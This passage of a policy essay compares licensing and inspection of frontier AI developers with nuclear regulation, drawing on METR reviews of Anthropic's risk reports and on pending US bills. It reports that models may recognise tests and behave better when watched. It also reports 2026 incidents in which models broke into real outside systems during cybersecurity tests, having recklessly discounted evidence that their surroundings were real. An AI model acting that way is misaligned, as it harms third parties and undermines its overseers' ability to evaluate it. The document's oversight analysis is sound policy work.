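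A trigger based on capability follows the risk more directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. A regulator can therefore use this trigger to decide who needs permission for internal use or release, but not for training. It also matters who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could take over AI research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since the previous report. It may have had good reasons, but a developer shouldn't be able to change the threshold that determines how strictly a regulator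 treats it.

The regulator could require a company licence once a developer's total computing power or spending passed a threshold. It would then matter less if any one model turned out to be cheap to train. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Smaller developers could use the notification route in Requirement 23, registering large training runs and reporting basic facts without waiting for permission, much like the registration and reporting that Anderljung and colleagues proposed. The regulator could then spot a cheap but dangerous model from an unlicensed company.

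### When an update needs a new review

Developers change their models so often that a regulator reviewing every change would have little time for other work. Nuclear regulators have the same problem, because plants regularly replace pumps and rewrite procedures. US rules let a plant's operator make many changes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The operator must first check each change against set criteria, such as whether it would increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally or create the possibility of a new type of accident. If the change meets any of the criteria, the operator needs a licence amendment. Otherwise, the operator keeps a written evaluation and reports the change later.

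An AI regulator could use the same method. A developer could correct a model's tone without review. It would need review for further training that sharply improved the model's hacking ability, or for removing a filter it had relied on in its safety case. Some important changes leave the model's parameters untouched. For example, letting an approved model run experiments overnight without supervision could increase the possible harm.

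A developer may not know how an update has changed a model. Engineers can usually say which systems a new pump affects, whereas training a model to write better code may change its behaviour elsewhere. A developer would therefore have to predict the effects of any substantial training and rerun key tests afterwards. New information can also make an old review obsolete. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments if they learned something significant about a model after release. Requirement 25 similarly requires review throughout a facility's life.

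### Eighteen months at the speed of AI

METR tracks AI progress by measuring time horizons. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for various tasks, most of them in software, then test which ones a model can complete. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

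If an AI regulator took 18 months to decide on a licence, the limit that Trump's 2025 order set for decisions on new reactors, the time horizon at the frontier would double five times, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. Over Amodei's 60 to 90 days, it would grow to between about 40 and 48 hours.

| Time before a decision | Doublings | Growth at the frontier | From 27 hours to |
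|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.55 | 1.5 times | 40 hours |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 864 hours |

These figures describe change outside the application, since the model under review stays the same. They also assume that the trend continues, which it would not if the licence applied to every frontier developer and held them all back. If the licence applied only to public release, developers could keep improving their internal models while the regulator studied an outdated one. A long review would widen the gap between what companies had and what the regulator understood. Time horizons don't measure danger, but a 32-fold change is large enough to undermine most of the assumptions in a safety case.

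### Can the evidence support a licence?

Nuclear reviewers know the physics well enough to calculate how quickly fuel will heat up if a reactor loses its cooling water. They can check their calculations against experiments at LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho that American researchers built and deliberately put through loss-of-coolant accidents. They can also draw on roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operating experience from the world's power reactors. A nuclear safety case can still be wrong, as it was at Fukushima, where TEPCO and its regulators underestimated the tsunami that could hit the plant.

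Reviewers of AI models have no comparable theory that predicts a model's behaviour from its design and training, so they rely on tests, records of past use and arguments about what would happen if something went wrong. Unlike a reactor pump, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good example of what an applicant might submit. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, makes eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment that might remain. Anthropic also listed limitations,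 including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed and that their abilities could change suddenly with scale. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which a nuclear regulator would be unlikely to accept as independent.

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their outside review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

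Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less to the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

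A regulator could use this review to justify either granting or refusing a licence. Based on the reviewers' best guess, Anthropic would pass a legal test that required catastrophic risk to be probably low, but it would fail one that required it to rule out misalignment with confidence. The legislature or regulator would have to choose the test before the first application arrived, because Requirement 24 calls for an "adequate" demonstration and nobody has agreed what that means for AI.

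The reason for METR's agreement also matters, because a safety case that depends on what a model can't do gets weaker as models improve. The review came out 97 days after the date the risk report covered, and at METR's doubling rate the time horizon of frontier models would have grown by a factor of about 1.85 by then. So the evidence might support a licence for particular models and uses, with an early expiry date, but it would not support an open-ended licence for whatever the company built next.

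Better access would help somewhat. For its November review of automated research, METR received a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic had not published. METR could also say whether Anthropic had removed anything important. Reviewers can improve a safety case as well as judge it. In May, METR (2026) published its original review, which found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Nuclear regulators similarly send questions until the applicant answers them or gives up. They can also demand the data by law, and the applicant cannot veto their conclusions.

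### Did licensing hold back nuclear power?

Critics of AI licensing cite the experience of the American nuclear industry. The NRC took almost four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, from 2008 to 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million working hours on its application to certify a single design. Few start-ups could afford that. A regulator also has a reason to be too cautious, since people will blame it for an accident but seldom for a reactor that nobody built. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly criticised Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". Large AI companies could afford requirements that kept out their smaller rivals.

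Regulation raised the cost of building nuclear plants, but it wasn't the only cause. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), which covers five decades of American plants, attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Regulation may have caused some of those soft costs. The paper also found that safety rules were only part of the reason containment buildings became more expensive. Even after they were licensed, Vogtle's reactors took more than eleven years to enter service, and they finished about $17 billion over budget. The owners of two similar reactors in South Carolina got their licences in 2012 and abandoned construction five years later.

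This defence of the NRC is less reassuring for AI. Four years of review is a modest part of a fifteen-year project, but a frontier developer may release several models a year, so even a six-month review could take longer than the rest of the developer's work. The delay would harm patients and researchers waiting for a better model as well as the company. However, one argument for reviewing models before release is that no one can recall a model once its weights are public, whereas an operator can shut down a faulty reactor.

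A company licence would let the regulator do most of the slow work once, by examining the developer's security, monitoring and testing methods. It could then review each new model in weeks, concentrating on what had changed. Reviewers could work that quickly only if they already knew the developer's systems when the application arrived, which is one argument for Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the companies.

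## Inspecting AI developers and enforcing the rules

A regulator grants a licence largely on evidence from the applicant. It then has to check whether the company keeps its promises, and respond if it doesn't.

### Inspection and enforcement in the standard

Requirement 27 of GSR Part 1 obliges the regulator to inspect facilities and activities to verify that the authorized party complies with the rules and its licence conditions. Under Requirement 28, inspections must include both planned inspections and reactive ones, which follow an unexpected event, and both announced and unannounced visits. Requirement 29 applies the graded approach to inspections. Inspectors must have free access at any time, limited mainly by the need to keep the plant safe. For example, an inspector can enter a control room in the middle of the night but can't insist on a test that would endanger the reactor.

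Requirement 30 obliges the regulator to have an enforcement policy. The mildest response is a verbal notification, which the regulator records. The regulator can then escalate to written notices, extra licence conditions, warnings, penalties and finally revoking the licence. The authorities may also prosecute, especially if the operator won't cooperate. At each significant step, the regulator must tell the operator in writing what is wrong and how long it has to fix it.

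The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows the upper end of this range. In 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining. The NRC later proposed a fine of $5.45 million. In 2006, the operator agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the reactor's condition.

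Under Requirement 31, a regulator that identifies a risk, including one that nobody foresaw during licensing, must require the operator to correct it. Paragraph 4.59 makes clear that this applies even if the operator has broken no rule. After Fukushima, for example, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, although they had not breached their licences. An AI regulator would need this power more than a nuclear regulator does, because its rules would miss more of the hazards.

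### Inspectors who stay on site

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. These inspectors are NRC employees, but they have an office at the plant and can go wherever its regular employees can. Plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The NRC limits how long inspectors stay at one plant to keep them from growing too close to the operator.

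Resident inspectors can still miss problems. At Davis-Besse, warning signs appeared for years, including rust that kept clogging the filters of air monitors near the reactor, but neither the operator nor the NRC worked out what they meant. On-site inspectors need the expertise to recognise a problem and the support to pursue it.

The nearest AI equivalent is in the SAFE AI Act. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on November 19, 2026, and Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to December 2. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The bill resembles the nuclear model, though the announcement doesn't mention nuclear regulation.

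According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Resident inspectors have a somewhat different job. They watch how a plant runs from day to day, while other NRC staff review its safety case. If the same evaluators tested a model and then monitored its use, they might be reluctant to find a problem their own tests had missed. The regulator could avoid this by giving the two jobs to different people.

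Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but would have to use them without evaluators inside the companies to supply the evidence.

### What an inspector would examine

A resident inspector at an AI company would need access to its computer systems more than to its buildings. Training records would show how much computing power each run used and whether the company had started any without permission. Access logs would show which models employees were using, what those models could do without approval, and who could copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

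Companies' internal use of AI systems deserves particular attention because outsiders know least about it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises an earlier Senate bill for not requiring companies to disclose systems before training or internal use. MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence an extinction threat, points out that without such disclosure the government can't be sure what companies have built until they release it.

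An inspector should also see complete test results, including failures and tests the company abandoned. METR saw the examples missing from Anthropic's public risk report only because Anthropic allowed it.

Staff often know about problems before inspectors do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that California's SB 53 requires companies to create confidential channels for employees' safety concerns and protects employees who raise them from retaliation. Nuclear workers can also take a concern straight to the NRC, including to the resident inspector at their plant. An AI regulator would need a similar route for employees who don't trust their company's own channel.

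### Can the industry inspect itself?

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj argues that AI companies should learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. The companies are "hostages of one another" because recklessness at one pressures the rest to follow. Bhardwaj still considers government regulation essential, but thinks companies could act sooner.

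The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant and grade it. INPO keeps the results confidential, which encourages candour, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. INPO is good evidence that competent peers can find faults a government inspector might miss.

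But INPO works alongside a regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years before the NRC shut it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. Most owners of nuclear plants were also local monopolies at the time, so they had less reason to hide good ideas from one another than frontier AI developers, which compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

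Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The groups called for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external use. Peer inspection could supplement those audits, and companies could start it without waiting for Congress.

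### Who may do the regulator's checking

Requirement 20 allows a regulator to get outside technical advice, but this doesn't relieve the regulator of its responsibilities. It must have enough expertise of its own to judge the advice, and its advisers must not have conflicts of interest. The NRC, for instance, relies heavily on national laboratories for research and calculations but makes the licensing decisions itself.

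The FRONTIER Act would give private experts a larger role. Under the July 2026 version, developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" for ongoing assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the requirement would cover about five companies.

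Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that a licensed market would draw money and talent into working this out. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, favours letting outside experts "take ownership of technical decision-making", partly because they could adapt as AI changed. But a regulator that left those decisions entirely to outside experts would conflict with Requirement 20.

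ARI proposes an arrangement closer to the nuclear rule. The government would provide the checks at first, because a private market for them doesn't exist yet, and could gradually hand the work to assurers it approves. It would always keep the authority to act if they failed.

Letting AI developers choose their evaluators is a bigger problem than having them pay for the evaluations, because a strict evaluator may lose business to a lenient one. Nuclear operators pay for their own inspections through the NRC's fees, but they can't choose their inspectors. Requiring evaluators to hold a licence that the government can withdraw reduces the pressure to be lenient, and having the government assign evaluators to companies would reduce it further.

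### When the government could stop a model

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

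| | Who checks | What allows intervention | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSR Part 1 | The regulator, with outside advice | Any identified risk, with a proportionate response | The regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | An imminent risk | The Commerce Department, with a hearing |
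| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | An imminent risk above the harm thresholds | A federal court |

The draft's thresholds match those in California's law, where they help define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for. Under Anthropic's draft, they would determine when the government may block a model, which is much more consequential. A model that might cause $900 million in damage would fall below the threshold. Requirement 31 would oblige a nuclear regulator to demand a correction long before a danger became that large.

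The court procedure would make intervention harder still. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge who would not have to defer to its judgement, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. The government would therefore have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas in nuclear licensing the operator has to show that its plant is safe.

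Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and it overrode some state laws, including those on third-party evaluation. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July to require such evaluation. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that this provision was still stuck in negotiations with the state's House in December.

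*Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. The company's head of federal affairs later conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Even Hashim, a critic, thought the draft handled company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

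Anthropic also has good reason to want a court involved, because the government had already restricted its Fable model on improvised legal authority. But a court doesn't have to rule before the government can act. The NRC can make an urgent order effective immediately, and the operator can then demand a hearing. An AI law could also allow immediate orders, which would expire unless a court promptly upheld them.

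The July version of the FRONTIER Act was closer to this. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes orders against imminent risks, a hearing for the developer and penalties of $10 million a day. But the bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Jared Kaplan says Anthropic used fewer to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so verifiers would have no federal definition of an acceptable risk.

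### How a regulator might handle the 2026 test incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not find that the models tried to conceal their actions in these four cases.

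A nuclear-style regulator would have stepped in before the tests began. It could have made the start of any test of hacking ability a hold point, so that the test could not begin until an inspector confirmed that the test network had no route to the internet. This check is simple and doesn't require a theory of how the model works.

The company would have had to report a break-in soon after discovering it. American nuclear plants must report the most serious events within an hour and many others within four or eight hours. SB 53 allows fifteen days for critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed 72 hours and covered some incidents that had caused no harm. The shorter nuclear deadlines would make sense here because the affected organisations need to secure their systems.

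The regulator would then order the company to stop similar tests and preserve its records, and send a reactive inspection team. The team would read the original logs instead of relying on Anthropic's summary, interview the staff who had set up the tests, and find out when the company first learned of each incident. The failure would be more serious if a break-in happened after the company had learned of an earlier one.

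Even if no rule covered a misconfigured test network, Requirement 31 would oblige the regulator to demand a correction, such as independent checks of network isolation. If Anthropic had broken a licence condition, the regulator could also issue a written notice and perhaps a fine. Revoking the licence would be excessive for a company that disclosed the incidents and fixed the cause, but would become more reasonable if the company kept repeating them.

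Reviewers would also reopen the safety case, because a model that ignores evidence that its actions are real could be dangerous outside a test too. The regulator would also check other developers. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe similar incidents, so the regulator would add the lesson to its general rules as well as to one company's licence.

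Under Anthropic's draft, these incidents would probably not have justified blocking a model unless the government could show an imminent risk of far greater damage.

### Revoking a licence after the weights are public

If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, revoking its licence can end almost all use of the model, provided the developer obeys and nobody has stolen a copy. Once the developer has published the weights, a government cannot recall the copies, and anyone with suitable hardware can keep running them. Revocation could still stop the developer from training a successor or selling access to the model, and the government could tell cloud companies within its jurisdiction not to host it.

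Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem with lost radioactive sources. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic and broke it open. Four people died. Punishing the clinic's owners could not contain the radiation, so the authorities had to find the material and clean up the city. Under Requirement 9 of GSR Part 1, governments must prepare protective measures for sources outside regulatory control. For a dangerous public model, these might include repairing vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The regulator should therefore treat the publication of weights as a separate hold point, with a stricter test than it applies to models the developer can withdraw.

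### Inspection across borders

A national inspector has no right to enter a foreign company's data centre. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses for safeguards, its checks against the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and looks for equivalents covering AI models and computing power. It rates each tool's feasibility by technical difficulty, the institutions and political support it needs, and how soon it could start. The paper takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

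A database of public information is one of the most feasible IAEA measures to adapt for AI. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and other material twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, since companies already publish some information about their models.

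Of the three tools the paper examines in detail, a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre is the closest to real inspection but also the least feasible, because it needs an international body with the power to demand it. Even a perfect inventory would reveal less than its nuclear equivalent, since inspectors who account for all of a country's plutonium know that none has gone into a bomb, but a complete list of chips doesn't show what the chips are computing. Krawec proposes combining sources, as the IAEA does, so that inspectors can compare a company's declarations with public information and their own measurements.

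Inspectors also depend on governments to act on what they find. Wasil describes how the IAEA investigated Iran's secret nuclear programme after Iranian whistleblowers exposed it. UN sanctions and negotiations led to a deal that included extensive inspections. It took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Wasil noted in 2024 that other countries still supported the deal. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and UN sanctions returned.

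The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has stronger formal inspection powers, including "challenge inspections" at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the ban, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil reports that the inspectors conducted no official investigation.

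An AI inspectorate that relied on the Security Council for enforcement would have the same weakness as the IAEA. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, could each veto the council's response to a violation.
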